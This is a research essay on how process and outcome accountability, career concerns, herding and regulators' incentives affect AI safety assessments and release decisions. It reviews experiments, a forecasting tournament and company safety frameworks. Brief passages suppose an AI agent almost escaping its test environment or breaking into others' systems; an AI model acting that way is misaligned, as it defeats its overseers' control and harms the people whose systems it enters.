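Something similar happened with loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. A 2009 study had found that accountability reduced it. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible, but neither had any effect in two experiments. They then repeated the original study with almost twice as many participants and again found no effect.

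Even the early results that hold up may not apply to companies. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory participants did not know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually have a manual, and can satisfy their evaluators by following it even when it is wrong. The experiments also varied more than whether participants answered for process or outcomes. Participants who answered for their process usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel that someone valued their opinion. Those who answered for outcomes sometimes just got a bonus for being right.

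*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability and decision-making, also separates experiments in which people explain their results from those in which they explain nothing. Paying a bonus without asking for an explanation is closer to an ordinary incentive than to accountability. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from people expecting to explain themselves.

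Sluga is less concerned than Patil and colleagues about the differences between laboratory and workplace, because researchers can test arrangements that no company uses yet, and companies can adopt the ones that work.

### Clues that add up and clues that interact

Process accountability seems to suit some tasks better than others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which participants made predictions from several clues. Participants held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for outcomes when each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, but not when the effect of one clue depended on another.

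This is because people make such predictions in two main ways. They either work out how much each clue matters and add up the effects, or remember similar cases and what happened in them. Having to justify a method makes people add up the clues more carefully, which helps if the effects do add up. But it doesn't improve their memory for similar cases, which is more useful when the clues interact.

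Suppose an AI agent causes harm only if it can find security flaws and has unsupervised internet access. The harm is 100 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The table compares the true harm with the predictions of the best rule that gives each condition a fixed weight, assuming all four combinations are equally common.

| Can find security flaws | Has unsupervised access | True harm | Best prediction from adding |
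|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 75 |

The rule overstates the harm from either condition alone and understates the harm from both together. A reviewer could defend every weight in the rule and still underestimate the most dangerous agent. Someone who remembered an earlier agent with both abilities might judge that agent more accurately, but would find it harder to justify the judgment in a report.

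The benefit of process accountability also varied with people's analytical intelligence and how much they liked to reason things through. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, it made people with a less rational thinking style apply their rules more consistently. Staff who assess risks at AI companies are presumably analytical already, so they may gain less from it.

Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance when clues interacted. This seems too strong, since de Langhe and colleagues reported only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared.

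Pressure to get results can also lead people to depart from a good rule. In 1986, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave participants a simple formula that was right about 70% of the time. Those who had an incentive to be accurate tried harder to beat the formula, used it less often and did slightly worse.

Jerel Slaughter and colleagues found in 2006 that pressure to justify a decision could also make people fall for a decoy, a clearly worse option that makes a similar one look good. A team that wanted an early release could exploit this by also proposing an even earlier one with fewer safeguards. That would make the early release easier to defend but no safer.

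### A ten-month forecasting tournament

People have little chance to learn from results in an experiment that lasts an hour. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran their experiment for almost ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. It was part of a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of the year. They gave probabilities with written explanations and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

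All participants took a 90-minute course that taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for accuracy, process, or both equally. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of about 13.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it depended on four things:

- how many forecasts the person made per question
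- how many links they included in their explanations
- how often they opened news stories on the tournament's website
- how many of the longer explanations, called key comments, they wrote.

The researchers chose these measures because they had predicted accuracy in the three previous years. Forecasters knew roughly how the score worked but not what it measured. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how useful it was and how well it applied the course. Each explanation had an average of 11 raters, who did not see the writer's name or probability.

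The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, where lower is better. It also shows how often a group's explanations led readers to change their own forecasts.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

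The difference between scores of 0.277 and 0.330 is about the same as the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 63% and always giving it 59%. The difference between individuals was much smaller. On average, people accountable for process scored only 0.018 worse than those accountable for accuracy, which is equivalent to about one percentage point. On another measure of error, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People accountable for both were about as accurate as those accountable for accuracy alone.

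Chang and colleagues don't explain why the averages differed more than the individuals did. Perhaps people who try to follow the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which averaging doesn't cancel out.

Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the earliest questions, although the researchers had thought process accountability might do better at first because it gives beginners something to follow. Those held accountable for accuracy pulled ahead on later questions, and their lead in the group averages also grew by about 0.04 between the opening and closing of a question. Most of this would probably not have shown up in a one-hour experiment.

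In all three groups, the more often people reported using the course's guidelines, the more accurate their forecasts were. Yet the group held accountable only for process, which had the most reason to follow the guidelines, was the least accurate. A habit may be less useful when people do it for a score than when they do it out of curiosity. Someone who opens ten news stories because a question puzzles them probably learns more than someone who opens ten to look diligent. An AI company that rewarded staff for recording objections might similarly get more objections but not better ones.

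Process accountability did make people's explanations more persuasive. When readers changed their forecasts, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. The process group's explanations therefore led to about 20 more improved forecasts per 1,000 readings than the accuracy group's. This is an advantage in a company, where the person who estimates a risk often has to convince someone else.

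The group with the most persuasive explanations had the least accurate forecasts. A board director who chooses between two risk estimates by how persuasive the arguments for them are could easily choose the less accurate one.

### Accountability or feedback

Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who answered for accuracy with forecasters who answered to nobody. The average forecasts scored 0.282 and 0.411 respectively, a much bigger difference than any between the accountable groups. But the researchers contradict themselves on whether they assigned people to these two groups at random. The unaccountable group also received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because another group that answered for accuracy scored 0.269 without training. Differences between the people in the two groups, or the lack of feedback, could explain much of the gap.

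The researchers randomly assigned people to answer for process or accuracy, which makes this comparison more trustworthy, but the two groups also received different feedback. People who answered for accuracy received Brier scores as questions closed, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. People who answered for process received a monthly process score. They learned how events turned out but didn't see their Brier scores until the season ended. The accuracy group may have done better mainly because its members could see how well they were doing.

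Results from the group accountable for both process and outcomes support this suspicion. Its members received both kinds of score, and as individuals they were about as accurate as people accountable only for outcomes. Having to explain their reasoning apparently did little harm as long as they could see how accurate they were.

More people also dropped out of the process group. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of those held accountable for accuracy. If the least committed people left, the process group's results may look better than they should.

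Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and they accept that better guidelines, or individual advice on how to apply them, might have closed the gap. But the guidelines they tested had improved accuracy in earlier years, and most companies have never tested theirs.

### Combining nine experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) combined nine experiments from seven articles, including the tournament, in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*. They expressed the differences in units of standard deviation, with negative numbers favouring outcome accountability.

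| Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 |
| Six with complex tasks | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 |
| Three with simple tasks | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 |

Overall there was no clear difference, but outcome accountability did better in complex tasks and process accountability did much better in simple ones. There are good reasons to trust these results less than the narrow intervals suggest.

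The classification of tasks as simple or complex was partly subjective. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task on how many actions it involved, how much coordination it needed and how much it changed over time. Predicting how applicants would do on a task that required abstract thinking scored 2 and counted as complex, while predicting how they would do on one that required orderly work scored 1 and counted as simple. Neither rating depended on whether the clues interacted, which was the distinction that mattered to de Langhe and colleagues.

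The experiments also produced inconsistent results. Chance could explain only about 4% of the variation among all nine results, 8% among those for complex tasks and 16% among those for simple ones. The published intervals seem to assume that all the experiments measured the same effect. A rough recalculation that allows the effect to differ between experiments gives a margin of error of 0.5 or more for complex tasks, about as large as the effect itself.

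The table of experiments also seems to contain a mistake. It lists groups of 207 and 215 people for the tournament, and the same numbers for a computer simulation by Walter Davis and colleagues. The group sizes add up to 1,362, but Sharon and colleagues give the total as 1,080. Another row lists a group with no members.

Someone probably copied the tournament's numbers into the wrong row. The width of the published intervals fits a total of about 1,080 people, which would leave about 140 for the simulation. In that case, the mistake is only in the table and the averages are unaffected. If the calculation used the wrong numbers, it gave the simulation about three times the weight it should have.

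Even without the mistake, about half the people in the experiments on complex tasks were in the tournament. Anyone who cites both the combined result and the tournament is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

### Explaining oneself when accuracy already pays

Most of these experiments compare process accountability with outcome accountability, so they can't show whether one helps or the other hurts. Hoffmann and colleagues instead compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who didn't.

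Participants learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of invented bugs to estimate how poisonous each bug was, on a scale from 0 to 50. They judged 250 bugs and found out the right answer after each one. Some participants also had to explain 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. The features interacted in the first experiment, which had 144 participants, and their effects added up in the second, which had 110.

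The researchers expected people who explained their judgments to be less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second, but neither happened. In a final test with new bugs, the typical error in the first experiment was 6.2 for people who had explained their judgments and 5.5 for those who had not. In the second experiment, the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. These differences were too small to count as evidence of an effect. Giving explanations didn't change people's strategies either, though people were slightly less confident immediately afterward.

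In both experiments, the quality of people's reasons had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Many participants mentioned only superficial features, perhaps because they didn't know how they were making their judgments. A reviewer at an AI company may likewise explain a risk estimate with sincere reasons that had little to do with how they reached it.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people's judgments worse. That is possible, but the tournament results suggest otherwise. Hoffmann and colleagues also paid their participants for accurate estimates, so even those who did not explain their estimates had a reason to be accurate. Their experiments therefore show only that explanations add little when people already get feedback and rewards for accuracy. The tournament's results for individuals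 are consistent with this, since people accountable for both process and accuracy were about as accurate as those accountable for accuracy alone.

### What kind of task an AI risk decision is

An AI risk decision includes both simple and complex work. Process accountability should suit the fairly simple work, such as checking that staff ran every planned test and switched on the monitoring. Estimating how much harm a model could do is harder because the dangers interact. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws is more dangerous if it has internet access, and more dangerous still if the monitoring is weak. Models also change every few months, so guidelines based on last year's models may miss a new danger.

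The tournament's apparent support for outcome accountability may not extend to release decisions, because the forecasters could learn from more than a hundred clear answers in ten months. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold with fewer chances to learn. Release decisions offer very few such chances, because major releases are infrequent and catastrophes are rare.

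The tournament is better evidence about forecasts of more frequent events, such as test results. Scoring those forecasts may well improve a company's risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether the executive who read the estimates made a sensible decision.

Companies also have to learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters. Keith Markman and Tetlock found that people accountable for their process reacted more strongly to near misses than people accountable for results, putting less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into ones that had nearly succeeded. If an agent almost escapes from its test environment, a company should want its decision-makers to become more cautious. But taking encouragement from near successes could make them too confident in a safeguard that almost worked. A near miss can also be a matter of luck, and then a strong reaction would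 be a mistake.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would separate what people answer for from the feedback they receive. The table shows which combinations the tournament left out.

| What forecasters answer for | See their accuracy scores during the trial | Tested in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Process | No | Yes |
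| Process | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | No | No |

The fourth group would be the most informative. If people held accountable for their process catch up once they can see their accuracy scores, a company could keep judging their reasoning and also give them the scores. If they stay behind, judging people on process probably distracts them from getting the answer right. The last group would show whether people try harder when they know someone will eventually score them, even if they learn nothing from the scores along the way.

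An AI company could run this trial with forecasts about its own tests and incidents. Everyone would answer the same questions, some about a single danger and others about a combination, to check whether process accountability loses its advantage when dangers interact. The organisers would also give the written explanations to randomly chosen colleagues and record whether those colleagues' forecasts improved. Without this step, the trial would miss the main benefit that process accountability showed in the tournament.

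A trial would struggle to recruit enough people. With about 600 people in each group, the tournament's difference of 0.018 between individuals was barely distinguishable from chance. A trial would need about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and no AI company has that many people assessing risks. Comparing group averages would be easier, because the difference in the tournament was large enough to detect with about 80 questions. But those averages came from hundreds of people, and a company's would come from a few dozen. With so few people, one unusually good forecaster could decide the result, so several companies would need to take part with several teams each.

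A large intelligence agency is the most realistic place for the full trial. It employs enough analysts, already grades them on process and asks them for probabilities. Its questions would be less about AI, but the results would still show whether experienced staff respond as the tournament's volunteers did. Workplace experiments on accountability are feasible, though they have been slow to appear. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reports that nobody had previously tested in a workplace whether accountability reduces discrimination, even though experts commonly recommend it for that purpose.

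## How career concerns produce herding and silence

In most accountability experiments, participants are accountable only until the session ends, but people who assess risks for a living also have to think about their next job. Economists call the wish to look able to present and future employers a career concern. It can make people prepare more carefully, but it can also conflict with the wish to be right. It can lead people to herd, which means following others' judgments against their own information, or to keep a worrying result to themselves.

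### Two assessors with reputations to protect

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the best-known model of how career concerns produce herding. In the model, managers sometimes ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. This is bad for society but rational for a manager worried about their reputation in the labour market. Scharfstein and Stein suggested that the same thing happens in decisions inside companies.

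Suppose two people assess an AI model that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each assessor has a 50% chance of being able, and neither knows whether she is. An able assessor notices a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If both are able, they notice the same clue, so they are right or wrong together. An assessor who isn't able can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The second assessor hears the first one's report before giving her own, and everyone later learns whether the model was safe.

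An employer who takes both reports at face value can work out the probability that the second assessor is able. The four combinations of ability are equally likely, and the middle columns show how often each combination would produce each result.

| Result | Both able | Only the second able | Only the first able | Neither able | Chance that the second is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
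| Both wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Only the second right | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Only the second wrong | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last column is the sum of the first two figures in the row divided by the sum of all four. For example, when both assessors are right, it is (0.80 + 0.40) ÷ 1.85, or 0.65.

Now suppose the first assessor has said "safe" and the second has evidence that the model is unsafe. The two pieces of evidence are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and the chance that the model is safe is 50% again. If the second assessor reports what she found, her expected reputation is half of 0.53 plus half of 0.13, or 0.33. If she agrees with the first, her expected reputation is higher, at half of 0.65 plus half of 0.46, or about 0.56.

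An employer who understands this will expect her to agree regardless of what she found, so the employer learns nothing from her agreement and her reputation stays at its starting value of 0.50. That is still better than 0.33, so she agrees anyway, and the board receives two assessments that reflect only one assessor's evidence.

In this example, being right alone is better for reputation (0.53) than being wrong together (0.46), contrary to John Maynard Keynes's 1936 claim that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The second assessor still conforms because being wrong alone is so damaging. Two able assessors would never disagree, so disagreement is already a bad sign, and a mistake makes it much worse. If both are wrong, they share the blame, because the same clue can mislead even able people.

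### How silence can start with the first assessor

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding usually doesn't require able people to make the same mistakes, contrary to the paper by Scharfstein and Stein on which they were commenting. Suppose able assessors notice separate clues, each right 80% of the time. The second assessor is then indifferent between honesty and agreement only if the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start. If it had a 60% chance of being safe and the first assessor said it was, a second assessor with contrary evidence can expect a reputation of 0.48 from agreeing and 0.42 from disagreeing, so the pull towards agreement is weaker but still there.

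The same analysis gives a more worrying result when harms are rare. Suppose 92% of the models that reach an assessor are safe. On average, assessors' evidence is right 65% of the time, since half of them are able and half are guessing. An assessor who sees a warning sign should raise her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 8% to 14%. That is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, so the company should hold the model. But there is still an 86% chance that the model is safe. Her expected reputation is 0.57 if she says "safe" and 0.33 if she says "unsafe", so she keeps the warning to herself and the company releases the model.

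In this case there is no earlier report to copy. The assessor stays silent because she must answer yes or no and her employer judges her on whether she was right. Asking her for a probability and scoring it with a proper scoring rule would help, because she would then do best by giving her actual estimate, 14%. It would help less if her employer mostly ignored the scores and remembered who had raised false alarms.

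The calculation also assumes that everyone eventually learns who was right. If an assessor's warning leads the company to hold back a model, that may never happen. She then has even less to gain from speaking up, although she is also less likely to be proved wrong.

### When people exaggerate to stand out

Career concerns can also cause overreaction instead of herding. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project. Able managers learn faster, so they have better reasons to change course when new information arrives. A manager who wants to look like a fast learner therefore overreacts to it early on. Later, the manager becomes too conservative, because a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions were mistaken.

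A new head of safety might similarly demand a delay on thin evidence in her first month, then refuse to revise a risk rating in her third year. An observer might call her reckless at first and stubborn later, but in the model her motive is the same both times.

Whether people herd or exaggerate depends partly on how much they know about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed the case where some assessors have private reasons to think they are able. With the numbers in the first example, a second assessor with contrary evidence gains by disagreeing if she has more than a 67% chance of being able, provided that employers take disagreement as a sign of such confidence. If able assessors notice separate clues, the threshold falls to 55%. But some less confident assessors will also disagree just to look confident, so the company gets some false disagreement in place of false agreement.

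People who are losing a contest also have a reason to stand out. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied analysts who compete for a place in a published ranking and for standing within their own firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than the leaders to make their forecasts bolder. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. This is another reason not to give a prize to the single most accurate forecaster.

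People are therefore more likely to herd when they are unsure of their ability, speak after others, and could lose their jobs over a mistake no one else made. They are more likely to exaggerate when they are confident, have fallen behind, or are new to a job in which others watch how quickly they respond to news.

Herding and silence can also occur in the same decision. In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013) modelled managers who put off abandoning failing projects because stopping would reflect badly on them. When a public shock forces a few projects to close, many other managers close theirs at the same time, including some the shock didn't affect. Managers who expect such a shock wait even longer, because it will let them blend in. An AI company with doubts about its safeguards might likewise wait to withdraw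 a model until a rival has had an accident, when withdrawing it would look like prudence rather than an admission that the safeguards were weak.

### Analysts and fund managers

Financial analysts are useful for testing these models because they make many dated forecasts, and researchers can see both the result and what happened to the analyst. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even when accuracy was the same, over forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

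A later dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015), estimated the size of these effects by following about 18,500 American analysts from 1983 to 2013. In an average year, 10.6% of them stopped producing forecasts, and the rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for the least accurate 5%. Bolder and younger analysts were also more likely to leave than equally accurate peers. The effects were smaller than in the earlier study and weakened after 2003, when American regulators acted against conflicts of interest at investment banks. Marcelino counted anyone who disappeared from the database as having lost their job, although some may have moved to a firm it didn't cover.

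*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) studied 453 people who ran American share funds between 1992 and 1994. Each year, on average, 15.5% of them lost their position and either left fund management or moved to a smaller fund, while only 2.8% were promoted. For young managers, the chance of losing the job fell steeply as returns rose from terrible to average, but fell little further as returns rose above average. A young manager who made an unusual investment could therefore lose her job if it failed and gain little if it succeeded.

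Young managers were also more likely to lose their jobs if their mix of industries differed a lot from that of similar funds, even when their returns were the same. As the models predict, they responded by holding more conventional portfolios and taking less of the risk specific to particular shares. In more recent years, however, fund companies have scrutinised experienced managers more closely, and inexperienced managers no longer take less risk than experienced ones.

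Beginners may stay close to the consensus partly because they know less and it makes sense for them to rely on others, not only because they fear for their careers. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they were experienced and had been accurate before. Employers may also have good reasons to distrust a bold beginner, because a few years of forecasts are a noisy measure of judgment. Beginners' conformity is therefore weaker evidence of career concerns than the finding that, at a given level of accuracy, bold forecasters are more likely to lose their jobs.

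Analysts as a group don't simply herd. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that on average analysts give too much weight to their private information, and more so when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus. An analyst may therefore be more willing to stand out with good news than with bad.

Employers may reward optimism as well as accuracy. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than equally accurate peers. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same was true across the industry during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Safety staff at an AI company also assess a product that their employer wants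 to sell, in the middle of a boom. They may follow a consensus among colleagues that is too optimistic, and a director would then learn little from hearing several of them agree.

### Regulators who avoid complaints

A regulator's mistakes tend to become public when somebody has a reason to complain. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who sets prices for a utility that knows its own costs better than she does. The utility protests and exposes her mistake if she orders lower prices after costs have risen, but says nothing if she leaves prices too high.

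Regulators in Leaver's model want both to serve the public and to earn the respect of their peers and future employers. Able regulators follow their evidence because they expect it to prove them right. Less able ones sometimes leave high prices alone, even without a bribe or job offer from the utility, because nobody will point out that mistake. Leaver calls this minimal squawk behaviour.

Short terms in office are a common remedy for regulatory capture because they give companies less time to win regulators over with favours. But they also encourage minimal squawk behaviour, because a regulator who will soon need another job has more reason to avoid public criticism.

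Leaver tested the two theories on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states from 1982 to 1990. State commissioners served fixed terms, most often four or six years. Commissions with longer terms held more reviews of the companies' prices, as her theory predicts and the capture theory doesn't. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about six percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where costs were falling fastest, which is when a commission should be thinking about lower prices, and there was no effect where costs were rising fastest.

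Changes in the law provide similar evidence. In five states that changed their commissioners' terms, the average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years, and the share of companies facing a new review fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. In states that kept long terms, that share fell from 57.1% to 24.5%. The decline was 26 percentage points larger in the states that changed terms, but the standard error is about 15 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

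The records don't reliably show who started each review. Companies often ask for one themselves because they want to raise prices, so more reviews don't prove that commissioners were tougher. But an extra year in commissioners' terms was associated with household prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. If longer terms had mainly encouraged companies to request increases, prices should have been higher.

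Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, which seems too high. Her figure implies that a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times the American average at the time. At 9,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $6.

In 2012, Severin Borenstein, Meghan Busse and Ryan Kellogg found a similar reluctance on the other side of the relationship, among people who buy natural gas for regulated utilities. A purchase that is sensible on average can still lose money, and a manager or regulator can see that loss afterwards, but nobody records the gain missed by not buying. Market data suggested that buyers avoided worthwhile trades when trading would have been most valuable, a pattern that was hard to explain with other theories.

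If a regulator delays an AI company's release, the company will complain the same day, with an estimate of lost sales and perhaps evidence that the model was safe. If the regulator approves a model with weak safeguards, the company may be the only one who knows. Minimal squawk behaviour would therefore make an AI regulator too lenient, whereas the official in the earlier example was too strict because newspapers blamed her for harm. A single regulator could feel both pressures. The pressure to be lenient would probably be stronger in quiet years, and the pressure to be strict would probably be stronger after an accident.

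If Leaver is right, the fixed terms that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for outside reviewers should be long. But a long term also protects a reviewer who favours the industry, which is the problem with insulation that Gersen and Stephenson identified.

### Publishing results and publishing opinions

Whether transparency makes advisers less timid depends on what becomes public. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between revealing the consequences of an expert's decision and revealing the decision itself. Revealing the consequences helps because the expert then wants them to be good. Revealing the decision can make the expert do whatever people expect an able expert to do, regardless of the evidence.

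For example, suppose half of all models have a serious flaw. Able assessors' evidence is right 70% of the time, so they see signs of a flaw in half of all cases. The other assessors are inattentive and see such signs only 10% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. An assessor again has an even chance of being able and doesn't know whether she is. The table shows what a board would conclude if it took reports at face value.

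| What the board learns | Chance that the assessor is able |
|---|---|
| She reported a flaw and was right | 0.88 |
| She reported a flaw and was wrong | 0.75 |
| She reported no flaw and was right | 0.44 |
| She reported no flaw and was wrong | 0.25 |
| Only that she was right | 0.58 |
| Only that she was wrong | 0.38 |

If the board can see what an assessor reported, a false alarm helps her reputation more than a correct all-clear. Every assessor then reports a flaw, and the reports become useless. If the board learns only whether an assessor was right, she helps her reputation most by reporting what her evidence supports. A company could do this by showing the board each assessor's accuracy score but not her individual forecasts.

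The example's assumptions were chosen to produce conformity. If assessors' evidence were much better, or if able and less able people raised the alarm equally often, disclosing the reports would do less harm. Prat's result is a warning that publishing opinions can backfire, but the size of the problem in real committees has to be measured.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, accidentally made it possible to study whether committee members speak differently when outsiders will read their words. Staff had long recorded the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, and members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider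 would read it with what they said once they knew outsiders would.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced disagreement with chairman Alan Greenspan's policy proposals less often after 1993. This supports Prat's prediction, but other changes at about the same time, including Greenspan's growing reputation, may also have discouraged dissent.

To separate the effect of publication from that of changes in the economy, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared newer members with experienced ones in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Publication should affect newer members more because their reputations are less established, while changes in the economy should affect both groups. They used software to sort what members said by topic.

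They found evidence of both better preparation and more conformity. After the change, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the economy, but they joined in less and talked more like Greenspan when it discussed policy. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much each member's topics influenced what others said later. Newer members became more influential, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

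Prat's model could not have predicted this result, because its experts can't work harder to become better informed. Influence is an indirect measure, since a well-prepared member can persuade colleagues of something false. Nobody has shown that publication led to better interest rate decisions. An AI company might get most of the benefit by giving outsiders the analyses its reviewers write before a meeting and keeping the discussion confidential. Reviewers would then have a reason to prepare and less reason to hold back in the discussion.

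Making decisions public can also make them easier to copy. Villatoro (2009), in *The delegated portfolio management problem*, showed that fund managers with good reputations may pay for their own research while those with poor reputations copy other managers. If regulators make funds disclose their investments more often, the copiers have more information to use. AI companies that publish their safety arguments give other companies the same opportunity to copy, although copying a good safeguard is useful whatever the motive.

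### Similar safety frameworks and clauses about rivals

AI companies' safety frameworks look alike. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published by March 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 |
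| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Most of the similarity among these frameworks has a simpler explanation than herding. METR itself introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Companies that start from the same proposal and sign the same promise will produce similar documents even if none of them looks at the others' work. The differences may be more informative. Promises to stop are among the least common elements, although outsiders care about them most. A company that only wanted to look responsible would presumably copy them too, so their absence from some frameworks suggests that companies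 also considered what they would have to give up.

Some frameworks also let a company lower its safeguards because of what a rival does. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a model with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current rules on when it would delay also depend on what its competitors do.

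Meta's version is less obvious. According to METR, Meta's framework defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would presumably not enable it uniquely, so the threshold might not apply.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. The 10% threshold in the earlier example came from a loss of 90 for releasing an unsafe model and 10 for a needless hold. Suppose attackers can already get most of what they want from a rival's model, so releasing another unsafe model would add a loss of only 30. The threshold rises to 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 25%. A company could then release a model with a 20% risk because the release would add less harm, even if its executives gave no thought to their reputations.

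This argument works for misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever model is least protected, but not for a model that acts against its maker's intentions. If one company's agents break into other people's systems, it is no less harmful for a second company's agents to do the same. The argument therefore doesn't justify a clause that relaxes protections against both dangers.

Competitor clauses can also make it easier to share the blame. An executive who releases a risky model alone and is wrong is in the worst row of the first table. If a rival has gone first, the executive can point out that another company's experts made the same judgment, and a clause written in advance makes this an official defence. OpenAI's requirement to admit the change publicly reduces the temptation somewhat, since it draws attention to the choice. But the company doesn't need anyone outside it to agree that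 the rival's release changed the risk.

The career models probably fit some people better than others. A founder who controls a company has little need to impress a future employer, although investors' opinions still matter. A hired safety reviewer, an outside evaluator or a government official hoping to work in the industry is much more like the second assessor in the example.

### Telling the explanations apart

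When several companies release similar models with similar safeguards in the same month, reputational herding is only one possible reason. They may also be competing for customers, learning from one another, or reacting separately to the same news. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), a post by researchers who study trading, warns that earlier studies often mistook such separate reactions for herding. Those studies looked for investors making similar trades at the same time, which can happen because everyone has read the same announcement.

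Honest learning is particularly easy to confuse with herding, and it can also lead to mistakes. Suppose several assessors with no career concerns judge in turn a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each with independent evidence that is right 65% of the time. If the first two say "safe", a third with contrary evidence should still say "safe", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third and reasons in the same way, as does everyone after that. The first two assessors will both be wrong in about 12% of cases, and the rest will then repeat their mistake, so a director who hears ten assessors agree may be getting the evidence of only two.

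Public decisions alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The most useful data would be estimates that staff wrote down and sealed before learning what a rival or colleague had decided, plus new private estimates made afterwards.

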